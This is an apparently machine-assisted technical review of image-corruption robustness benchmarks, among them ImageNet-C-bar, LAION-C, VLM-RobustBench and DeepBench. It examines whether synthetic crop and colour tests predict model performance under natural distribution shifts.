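The measure failed for brightness (a correlation of 0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). With features from a different network, the correlation for brightness fell to 0.08. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies so much between photographs that the features represent it poorly. In a colour test, a large distance is therefore not good evidence that brightness changes are new to a model. The correlation for contrast was 0.66, so the measure may still work for some changes of tone. The 15 corruptions don't include hue rotation or crops, so we can't assume that it works for them.

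### Building a different benchmark of equal difficulty

If augmentations succeed because they resemble ImageNet-C, they should help less on corruptions that don't. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, at ten strengths, keeping the pictures recognisable to people.
2. They assembled many candidate sets of ten corruptions. In each set, a network with standard training had an average error within 1 percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
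3. They measured how far each new corruption lay from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C, using the distance between average features.
4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance.

The final set includes checkerboards, sparkles, wave patterns and the distortion of light passing through water. Matching the difficulty was essential because stronger distortions probably lie further from ImageNet-C, so choosing by distance alone would have selected the hardest ones. Mintun and colleagues settled on the procedure before looking at how the augmentations performed.

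The table gives the average error, in per cent, for ResNet-50 networks. AutoAugment combines ordinary image operations according to learned rules, Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches, and Stylized-ImageNet repaints photographs in various artistic styles. DeepAugment alters pictures by running them through an image-processing network whose internal workings have been disturbed.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Change in points |
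|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | +3.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 |

Every augmentation method tested did worse on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar than on those in ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian's error rate was 5.7 percentage points lower than AutoAugment's on ImageNet-C, but 0.9 points higher on ImageNet-C-bar. Its advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1.

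DeepAugment with AugMix had the same 7.3-point increase, but was still 9.4 points better than standard training and had the lowest error on both benchmarks. The increase alone would make it look as narrow as Patch Gaussian, so testers should also report how much of the original gain remains.

The errors of five other models, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, so ImageNet-C-bar isn't simply harder for every model except the baseline.

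The average still depends heavily on which ten corruptions are chosen. Without the checkerboard and a type of noise with dark pixels, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would score 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training. Even DeepAugment with AugMix, which cut the error on single-frequency waves by 31 points, improved by only 2.3 points on one of the sparkle corruptions. A crop test and a hue test should likewise have separate scores, because their average could hide a complete failure on one.

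### Holding out whole families of transformations

Developers often remove a benchmark's exact operations from training before they claim robustness to them. The motion-blur experiment shows why this isn't enough. The same problem can easily occur in a colour test. A training recipe may leave out hue rotation but randomly shuffle the red, green and blue channels, and a 120° hue rotation in HSV is one of those shuffles. Similarly, training that enlarges images and shifts them within the frame can produce most of what a random crop produces.

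Mintun and colleagues propose treating each transformation as a data point, so that the augmentations form a training set and the corruptions form a test set. Both sets are very small. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, and several augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic operations. If a developer repeatedly adjusts a scheme to improve its ImageNet-C score, the scheme may fit those 15 corruptions and help little with others.

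Their remedy is to divide the transformations into a validation set, for choosing the recipe, and a test set, for the final score. The two sets must be dissimilar. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C don't meet this condition, because speckle noise is too much like the other noises and Gaussian blur too much like the other blurs.

A developer interested in crops and colour could, for example, use noise and blur to choose between recipes, then run the crop and hue tests once at the end. Hue rotations of 60° and 90° should stay on the same side of the split between selection and final testing, and so should crops and zooms. Both sets can use the same photographs, since the split tests generalisation to new alterations. Keeping some photographs back for the final tests would also guard against choosing a recipe that happens to suit the pictures used for selection.

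Such a test covers only the families of transformations it holds out. If a recipe tuned on blur also succeeds on hue rotation, that is good evidence that it wasn't fitted to hue, but weak evidence that it works for transformations in general.

### Saved files and pixels in memory

Two teams can apply the same corruption but test different images if only one of them compresses the results. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage. JPEG compression discards some of the finest detail, which may include part of the noise. Mintun and colleagues applied all corruptions in memory instead, and they warn that the difference can affect results, especially for corruptions with fine detail.

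Compression can affect colour tests too. JPEG files usually store colour at a lower resolution than lightness, which softens sharp boundaries between colours. For crops, the effect depends on whether the picture is compressed before or after cropping. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so enlarging a crop of 25% of the area to the original size turns any visible blocks into squares of 16 by 16. Saving the crop as another JPEG adds a second grid.

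The safest method is to alter the images in memory or save the altered images in a lossless format such as PNG. If compression is unavoidable, the tester should compress the unaltered images in the same way. A report that compares scores from the downloaded ImageNet-C files with scores from corruptions applied in memory should note the difference.

### LAION-C and web-trained models

Mintun's comparison depends on knowing how a model was trained. Training sets of web images probably already contain ordinary noise and blur, so Li and colleagues interpret the high ImageNet-C scores of models such as CLIP with caution. Across the models they tested, average accuracy on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C stayed close to or above 60% even as the corruptions became more severe.

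LAION-C uses six distortions that are unlikely to be common on the web. Li and colleagues applied each at five intensities to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as birds, boats and chairs, for a total of 131,040 test images. They removed photographs that also showed an object from another category. The accuracies below are for a large transformer trained first on LAION and then on ImageNet, before and after further training on the distortions.

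| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with small pictures of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Displaces strips of the image and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares lighter or darker | 88.2% | 97.8% |
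| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping figures | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6% | 67.4% |

On undistorted photographs, the same model scored 99.8% before the extra training and 99.2% after it.

The extra training tested whether the distortions had left any usable evidence. The model recovered 42 points on vertical lines, so much of the loss there came from unfamiliarity. The result for stickers is less clear, because almost a third of the answers were still wrong and some patches may have hidden the object completely. Li and colleagues call the accuracy after training an upper bound for ordinary models, but a better network or longer training might exceed it. They also say the model probably used features that people would not.

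Nineteen students also classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory and gave 11,400 answers. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, far longer than in the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues. For each distortion, Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model. The two performed similarly on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model did far better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard.

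If each person's 600 answers were spread evenly across the 30 combinations of distortion and intensity, each person's accuracy on a combination is based on only about 20 images. With so few images, chance inflates the best person's score, which makes the models' large leads more convincing and the near-ties harder to interpret.

The best models also made different mistakes from people. Li and colleagues measured error consistency, where 0 means two observers err on the same images only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they err on exactly the same ones. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and models, about the same as in earlier work with older models.

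ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C are both designed to avoid familiar corruptions, but they differ in how they handle difficulty. Mintun and colleagues kept ImageNet-C-bar's average difficulty equal to ImageNet-C's, so a change in error is easier to attribute to the dissimilarity of the corruptions. Li and colleagues selected LAION-C's distortions partly because models performed poorly on them, so a lower score reflects both novelty and difficulty. LAION-C's images are also public and may be included in future web collections, so testers will have to check whether they are still out of distribution for each new model.

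### Corruptions in vision-language models

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the largest recent set of corruptions for models that answer questions about pictures. It has 49 perturbations, 42 with three severities and 7 that are either on or off, making 133 settings. Its colour changes are much broader than those in ImageNet-C and include darkening as well as brightening, hue shifts of 10°, 40° and 90°, greyscale, inversion and swapped colour channels. None of the perturbations is named as a crop.

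Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters and based their main results on nine of them. They used 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which has harder, exam-style questions. They also asked every question without its picture, which lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where many answers evidently didn't depend on the image. Any crop or colour test of such models needs the same control, because a model that doesn't use the picture will appear perfectly robust.

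On MMBench, the average drops for some of the perturbations were as follows.

| Perturbation | Drop in points |
|---|---|
| Greyscale | 3.2 |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.2 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Frosted-glass blur, low severity | 8.1 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |

The strongest "upsample" setting hurt every model the most, lowering accuracy by 26 to 34 points. Strong JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than 1 point for the Qwen and InternVL models. Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are fragile to spatial changes but robust to most changes of colour and tone. They suspect that distortions of local structure disrupt the small patches that a vision transformer divides the image into.

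The pattern is plausible, but the tests don't isolate that cause. Upsampling enlarges the picture by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6, and it is unclear from the description whether the code then crops the result to its original size. If it does, the strongest setting keeps only 1/36 of the area, or 2.8%. The Qwen models' drop grew from 2.3 points to 13.1 and then 28.7, which may be because the crop more often removed the part of the picture needed to answer. If the models received the whole enlarged picture, the same drops would show a striking weakness in how they handle resizing.

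Some perturbations also change the correct answer. Flipping a picture horizontally moves an object on the left to the right and reverses any writing, and inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about colour. Saxena and colleagues report no human accuracy on the altered images, so some of the drops in accuracy may occur because the original label no longer fits the image.

#### Does more distortion always mean more errors?

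Saxena and colleagues also argue that visual severity is a poor guide to difficulty. Part of their evidence is that mild glass blur did more harm than many stronger changes of other kinds. But the levels for different operations have no common scale, so "low" glass blur may be a strong setting.

Glass blur also did less damage as its severity rose, with drops of 7.0, 5.6 and 4.1 points for the Qwen models. It scrambles neighbouring pixels and then smooths them, and the severity setting changes only the smoothing. Stronger smoothing may hide the scrambled pixels, in which case raising the severity has two opposing effects.

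Errors failed to rise consistently with severity in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues attribute these reversals to the models because fixed random seeds make every run repeatable, but the seeds don't remove the uncertainty from using 869 questions. At low severity, an average of 1.8% of MMBench answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. By the paired formula, this gives a margin of error of about 1.1 points for one model's drop in accuracy. Most low-severity drops were 1 point or less, so many reversals could be due to chance.

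The figures for strong darkening are also hard to reconcile. The reported average drop is 1.6 points over the nine models but 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, even though only 2.5% to 4.0% of the Qwen models' answers went from right to wrong. By either figure, darkening lowers accuracy much less than upsampling does.

### Choosing corruptions for a particular use

A fixed benchmark gives snow and motion blur equal weight, whether the camera will be on a car or in a factory. Koddenbrock and colleagues designed DeepBench to choose corruptions by application. The user describes where the images will come from, and a language model, GPT-4o by default, selects suitable operations from a list of 16, along with their settings. The list includes brightness, contrast and a global colour shift, but no crop.

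Koddenbrock and colleagues tried six applications, including driving, satellite images and handheld photographs of food. For each, they asked GPT-4o ten times to choose operations and kept those it chose in most runs. It consistently chose brightness and contrast, also chose clouds for satellite images, and never chose rain for medical scans. Its choices agreed with the researchers' own short list of obvious operations and implausible ones.

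This shows that the selections are sensible, but the ten runs are weak evidence that they are right. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, so it would tend to repeat a mistaken choice. Measurements from the actual cameras would be better evidence, especially for how much brightness or colour varies.

The choice of score also affected which model looked most robust. CLIP had the lowest mean corruption error in all six applications. In the medical task, identifying the type of scan, CLIP had 97% accuracy on clean images, while SigLIP, a similar model, had 59%. SigLIP's corruption error was 3.4 times CLIP's, but its relative corruption error was lower, at 0.99 times CLIP's.

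The lack of crops is a serious gap for the food photographs, because people hold their phones at different distances and often cut off part of the plate. DeepBench accepts new operations written in Python, so a tester can add crops and base their range on a sample of real photographs.

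## How the tests relate to shifts in real data

A crop or colour test costs far less than a new set of photographs, so testers would like its score to predict how a model will do on new photographs. That hope can rest on any of three claims:

- Models that do well on the synthetic test also do well under natural shifts.
- Training a model on the alteration makes it do better under natural shifts.
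- The alteration resembles the changes that the model will meet in use.

Comparing many existing models can show whether scores on synthetic crops and colour shifts correlate with scores on real shifted data. Showing that training on these alterations helps requires training the same model with and without them. Showing that the alterations resemble real shifts requires images from the place where the model will be used. Most of the research dates from 2019 to 2021 and concerns networks trained on ImageNet or similar labelled datasets, so it applies only loosely to current models trained on web data.

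### The natural tests

Researchers have mostly used four kinds of natural test:

- ImageNetV2 repeats the collection of the ImageNet test set. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, put the usual drop in accuracy at 11 to 14 points. They also cite a reanalysis that reduces it to 3.6 points by correcting for bias in how the new images were selected.
- ObjectNet shows everyday objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
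- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 gets 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes wrong, but 63.9% of the renditions.
- Video tests compare frames a fraction of a second apart, which look nearly identical to people.

The collectors of ImageNet asked for photographs only, so ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and toys, is far from the training data of a model trained on ImageNet alone. Instagram contains such images too, and Taori and colleagues warn that this may explain the high scores of some models trained on Instagram pictures.

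### High correlations across video frames

Gu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that crop and colour tests predict behaviour on real images. They measured the conditional accuracy of 24 models on the five video frames before and the five after each labelled frame, all within a third of a second. They also measured it on ten synthetic distortions, each at five strengths.

The correlation with stability across video frames was 0.97 for translation, 0.96 for saturation, 0.95 for hue and 0.93 for brightness. It was only 0.50 for blur and −0.1 for pixelation. All the models had trained with random crops and without colour distortion, so differences in colour augmentation can't explain the result. Gu and colleagues concluded that translation, saturation and hue are good proxies when no suitable video is available.

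However, the video test was not a distribution shift for these models, because they had trained on single frames from the same collection of videos. Gu and colleagues point out that neighbouring frames come from the same distribution. The translation test moved the crop, and training had already included random crops. The correlation of 0.97 therefore relates two kinds of variation that were both present in training, so it can't show that a crop test predicts accuracy on a new dataset.

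The 24 models also form two separate groups. The 12 trained from scratch were between 72.5% and 80.4% accurate, while the 12 that started from ImageNet weights were between 83.9% and 88.7% accurate. Two such groups can produce a high correlation by themselves. Suppose that the groups differ by d on both scores, and that within each group the scores vary independently with standard deviation σ. The correlation over all the models is then

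(d²/4) / (d²/4 + σ²).

If d is 6σ, the correlation is 0.90, even though neither score predicts the other within a group. The published correlations pool both groups. Separate correlations for each group would show how much of the relationship remains among models with the same starting point.

### Low correlations with new datasets

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Among the 78 ordinary models used to fit the baseline, standard accuracy alone explained practically all of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. For a tester choosing among such models, a crop or colour score therefore adds little to standard accuracy as a predictor of performance on new photographs.

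They next asked whether synthetic tests predict effective robustness, the part of a model's accuracy on shifted data that its accuracy on standard data doesn't explain. They tested this only on the remaining models, which had been trained for robustness or on extra data. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was just 0.24.

A model can improve greatly on synthetic corruptions but only slightly on a natural shift. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 58.3% on the corruptions, compared with 41.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2, the natural test, its effective robustness was −0.1 points, compared with −0.8 for the ordinary network.

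Sampling error probably lowered the correlation somewhat. Most of the models lie within about a percentage point of the baseline on ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 images, so each model's measured accuracy has a standard error of up to half a point. Some of that error is common to all the models and cancels out when they are compared, but the rest obscures small differences between them. The true correlation may therefore be stronger than 0.24. It would still have little practical value for ImageNetV2, because the models differ so little there once standard accuracy is accounted for.

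### Brightness, saturation and greyscale

An average over many corruptions can hide a useful one, so Taori and colleagues also examined each corruption separately. Brightness and saturation were among the best predictors of effective robustness on new datasets. The table gives the correlations between effective robustness to each colour change and effective robustness on the two datasets. The first number is for changes applied in memory, and the second is for images saved as compressed files.

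| Colour change | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.34 / 0.56 | 0.11 / 0.48 |
| Saturation | 0.35 / 0.55 | 0.08 / 0.43 |
| Contrast | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.28 |
| Greyscale (one version only) | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.56, accounts for only 31% of the variation in effective robustness. Another reason for caution is that saving the images raised the correlation with ObjectNet from 0.11 to 0.48. The file format should hardly matter if brightness itself is the useful signal, so part of the signal may be how models handle the saved files.

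The list contains no hue rotation, translation or crop, so the low correlations are direct evidence about some colour tests but only indirect evidence about hue and crop tests.

### Why the two studies disagree

Replying directly to Gu and colleagues, Taori and colleagues give standard accuracy as the main reason that scores on recoloured images and neighbouring video frames rise together. A more accurate model tends to do better on both, so the scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. Conditional accuracy removes only part of this effect, because even on images that two models both get right, the more accurate model probably has more margin for a small change.

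Gu and colleagues' results support this explanation. In their experiments, accuracy was correlated with robustness to colour distortions but not to the noisier ones. Robustness to the distortions that showed this correlation was also the best predictor of video stability.

A partial correlation estimates how much of a relationship remains after allowing for a third variable. If r_sv is the correlation between the synthetic and video scores, and r_sa and r_va are their correlations with standard accuracy, it is

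(r_sv − r_sa r_va) / √[(1 − r_sa²)(1 − r_va²)].

For hue, r_sv is 0.95. If both scores had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, the partial correlation would be only 0.15. If both had a correlation of 0.90, it would be 0.74, and hue would be a useful proxy even after controlling for accuracy. A small difference in how closely the scores follow accuracy can therefore reverse the conclusion, so anyone who proposes a proxy test should publish all three correlations.

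But the common cause doesn't account for everything. Both studies used videos from the same YouTube collection, but they rank the distortions in very different orders. The table compares each distortion's correlation with video stability in the two studies, using the in-memory distortions from Taori and colleagues.

| Distortion | Gu and colleagues | Taori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.27 |
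| Brightness | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | −0.50 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 | 0.53 |

Controlling for accuracy would lower the colour correlations, as expected from the common cause. But if pixelation scores were unrelated to accuracy, controlling for it could not make the −0.10 correlation positive. The choice of models is a likely reason for the difference. Gu and colleagues tested ordinary architectures, while Taori and colleagues' correlations cover models with special training or extra data. These include networks trained against adversarial images, which averaged 4.9 points of effective robustness on the YouTube frames. If such networks also handle compression and pixelation well but low contrast badly, they could account for much of the pattern in the right-hand column.

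The video tests also differed. Gu and colleagues averaged over neighbouring frames, while Taori and colleagues scored the worst frame in each neighbourhood. People had also checked the frames Taori and colleagues used, to make sure that the object was visible, correctly labelled and not too blurred. In Gu and colleagues' earlier test, a model could lose credit because the object had left the picture.

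Standard accuracy probably explains most of the high correlations for colour, but the two studies together don't show how much correlation would remain for hue or translation after correcting for accuracy. Finding out would require running both tests on the same models and video frames, with the same correction.

### Selecting corruptions that predict better

If some corruptions predict natural shifts better than others, a well-chosen set might predict them better than ImageNet-C does. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) tried to build such a set in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They trained networks on each of 40 corruptions, measured how much training on one helped with another, and grouped corruptions with similar patterns. One of the six groups contained mainly spatial transformations, another mainly lighting changes and a third mainly colour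 distortions.

The groups also fitted the behaviour of 21 other models. The average correlation between robustness to two corruptions was 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups. A tester therefore can't use a colour score to estimate how a model handles spatial changes, or vice versa.

Laugros and colleagues next drew thousands of random benchmarks from these groups and compared them with five natural tests. The average correlation for benchmarks of six corruptions was 0.67 with two groups represented, 0.69 with three and 0.72 with all six. It reached 0.75 with three corruptions from every group, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for two existing benchmarks. Covering more kinds of change therefore helps modestly, and a test with only crops and hue rotations covers few kinds.

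These correlations are much higher than Taori and colleagues' 0.24, mainly because Laugros and colleagues scored models by the plain drop in accuracy, which tends to be larger for less accurate models. They say that the models' standard accuracies were comparable, but the set runs from a ResNet-18 to large networks pretrained on extra data. In Taori and colleagues' list, the standard accuracies of such models range from about 70% to over 80%, so standard accuracy is still a common cause of the drops being compared.

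It may also explain a result that puzzled Laugros and colleagues: the existing benchmarks predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the new ones did, unlike on most of the other natural tests. Their correlations were 0.86 and 0.92, against 0.79. Standard accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 results almost perfectly, so a benchmark whose scores closely follow standard accuracy should predict them best.

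### Whether training on the alteration helps

A correlation can't show that training on an alteration will help on new photographs. Taori and colleagues give a counterexample, a network trained on changes in saturation. Its accuracy fell by only 1% on images with altered saturation, compared with 12% for a baseline network. Across video frames, however, it fell by 18%, nearly as much as the baseline's 19%.

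Their list of models includes several ResNet-50s, each trained on one colour change. The last column gives effective robustness in percentage points.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1% | −0.4 |
| Brightness | 75.3% | −0.3 |
| Saturation | 74.9% | −0.3 |
| Contrast | 72.0% | −0.4 |
| Greyscale | 63.3% | +0.5 |

Brightness and saturation shifts may be among the better predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but training on these shifts barely changed effective robustness. The greyscale network gained almost a point of effective robustness but lost nearly 13 points of standard accuracy, so it would do much worse on new colour photographs. Each row is a single network, so differences of a tenth of a point are not meaningful.

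The evidence for crops is similar. The list includes two ResNet-18s from a study of rotation and translation, one with standard training and one labelled as trained without crops. The model with standard training had a standard accuracy of 71.3% and an effective robustness of −0.1 points on ImageNetV2, while the model without crops had 65.4% and 1.2 points. If accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises about point for point with standard accuracy, the model with standard training should still be four or five points more accurate on the new photographs. Random cropping therefore appears to improve accuracy on new photographs by making the classifier better overall, without giving additional protection against the shift.

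Correcting the difference in apparent object size between training and testing had the same kind of effect. Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for larger test images. It had higher standard accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 but almost the same effective robustness, at −0.7 points compared with −0.8 for the ordinary model.

#### Shifts where augmentation does help

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that the natural tests in an early version of Taori and colleagues' work were too narrow to support a general conclusion. On ImageNet-R, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 58.9%, and combining it with DeepAugment lowered the error to 53.2%. The gain did not come from higher accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same classes, where the error was 8.0% with the combined method and 7.9% without either method.

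Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R to their tests and confirmed the gain, measuring 10.2 points of effective robustness for the ResNet-50 with the combined augmentation. Across all their non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and to ImageNet-R was only 0.35, but it was 0.76 in a subgroup that excluded adversarially trained networks and those trained on extra data. A corruption test can therefore be a good proxy for one natural shift and one family of models but not for others.

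Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. The methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these, and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix did best. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that augmentation works best on corruptions it resembles, because both methods change texture and fine detail, as renditions and blur do.

The same methods helped little when the framing changed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to label clothing in photographs with medium occlusion and no zoom, then tested them on photographs with other settings. The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 for pictures that can have several labels. Random Erasing blanks out rectangles in the training images, and Style Transfer repaints them in artistic styles.

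| Training | Usual photographs | Heavy occlusion | Medium zoom | Large zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.6 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 73.3 |
| Random Erasing | 78.9 | 42.6 | 48.8 | 73.4 |
| Style Transfer | 80.2 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 72.5 |
| AugMix | 80.4 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 73.1 |

Random Erasing imitates occlusion directly, but gained only 1.4 points under heavy occlusion, about as much as it gained on the usual photographs. Style Transfer, which doesn't hide any of the image, gained slightly more. Oddly, medium zoom did far more harm than large zoom. The two zoom sets probably differ in other ways, such as which clothes they show.

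A change of camera is a natural comparison for colour tests. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to identify types of shop from Google Street View pictures and tested them on pictures from an older camera system. The error of a standard ResNet-50 rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%, whereas it rose to 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error on French shops by 1.3 points. If the differences between cameras are this small, even perfect robustness to colour would hardly change the results, and collecting pictures from more countries would be a better use of effort.

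#### When crops and jitter match the shift

Wiles and colleagues trained over 85,000 models on six datasets to compare the usual combination of random crops and colour jitter with 18 other approaches, including larger networks and pretraining. Together with pretraining on ImageNet, this combination was the most consistent method when the test data contained attribute values missing from the training data.

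Whether colour jitter helped depended on the dataset. It was essential on two sets of simple objects, where the networks had to name shapes in colours they hadn't seen. Jitter added some of the missing variation to the training images, which made them more like the test images. On microscope images of tissue from several hospitals, it lowered performance.

That last result is surprising because hospitals stain tissue differently, so colour is one of the main differences between their images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a network designed to handle changes in saturation made far fewer errors on tissue from a new hospital. Since tolerating colour changes can help with this task, the harm may come from the kind or strength of jitter. Jitter designed for everyday photographs could hide small differences in stain that help to identify a tumour. Wiles and colleagues recommend augmentation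 that approximates how the real images vary, and suggest learning the augmentation from data if simple operations don't help.

In a more recent example, *CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts ImageNet and generated pictures with gradual changes in appearance. The model's accuracy improved on a shifted set of real images, without a significant loss on ImageNet. This supports training on suitable synthetic shifts, but generating images can change much more about a scene than cropping or rotating the hue can.

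### Street scenes in bad weather

A larger recent comparison, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), studied models for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The paper tested them on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at medium strength, and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

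The score was mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes. Across models, the average score on the corruptions correlated at 0.76 with the score on the real photographs. The correlations for particular pairs varied widely.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
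| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, and that photographing real conditions is unnecessary. The second conclusion goes too far. They correlated the raw scores without allowing for each model's score on clean images, so a generally better model would do well on both tests. The 2019 video study has the same problem. A correlation of 0.76 can help rank models, but it doesn't show how many points a model will lose in fog.

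The low figure for brightness is also only weak evidence against colour tests. The brightness corruption lightens pictures, whereas night darkens them and adds headlights, glare and sensor noise. A darkening test might do better, especially with added noise. However, synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so looking like the real shift isn't enough to make a test the best predictor.

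There is even less evidence for models trained on web images. If their training data already includes ordinary corruptions, as Li and colleagues argue, the correlations among ImageNet-trained networks may not apply to them. A tester needs to check a crop or colour score against some natural images before using it as a proxy with these models.

### Whether the alteration resembles the images in use

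A synthetic test could perfectly imitate a change that rarely happens. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that it is uncertain how often corruptions occur in the real world, and gives this as a reason to preserve standard accuracy while improving robustness.

Frequency can matter as much as the test scores. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on whole objects, 80% when half the object is in the frame and 60% when only a quarter is. If 70%, 20% and 10% of the pictures in use are of these kinds, its overall accuracy will be

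0.7 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%.

If the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%, the overall figure will be 75%. The crop test gives the same three scores in both cases, so only a sample of real pictures can show which overall figure applies. The mix can also change which model is best. *CNS-Bench* found that the ranking of models on contrast changes depended on the strength of the change, which a single average hid.

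Even with the right shares, an enlarged crop differs from a photograph taken from closer up. Moving the camera closer captures new detail and changes the perspective and focus, while enlarging a crop only spreads out the existing pixels. Similarly, multiplying the colour channels imitates the colour of a warmer lamp but not the shadows and reflections it would create.

A tester can measure this difference with pairs of photographs. For a crop test, the tester photographs each object from a distance and from close up, then crops the distant photograph to match the framing of the close one. Suppose a model gets 80% of 300 close-ups right but only 70% of the matching crops, and in 20% of the pairs it gets exactly one of the two pictures right. The 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 5 points, so the crop test clearly exaggerates the loss from close framing. For a colour test,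 the tester can photograph the same objects under two lamps and recolour one set to match the other.
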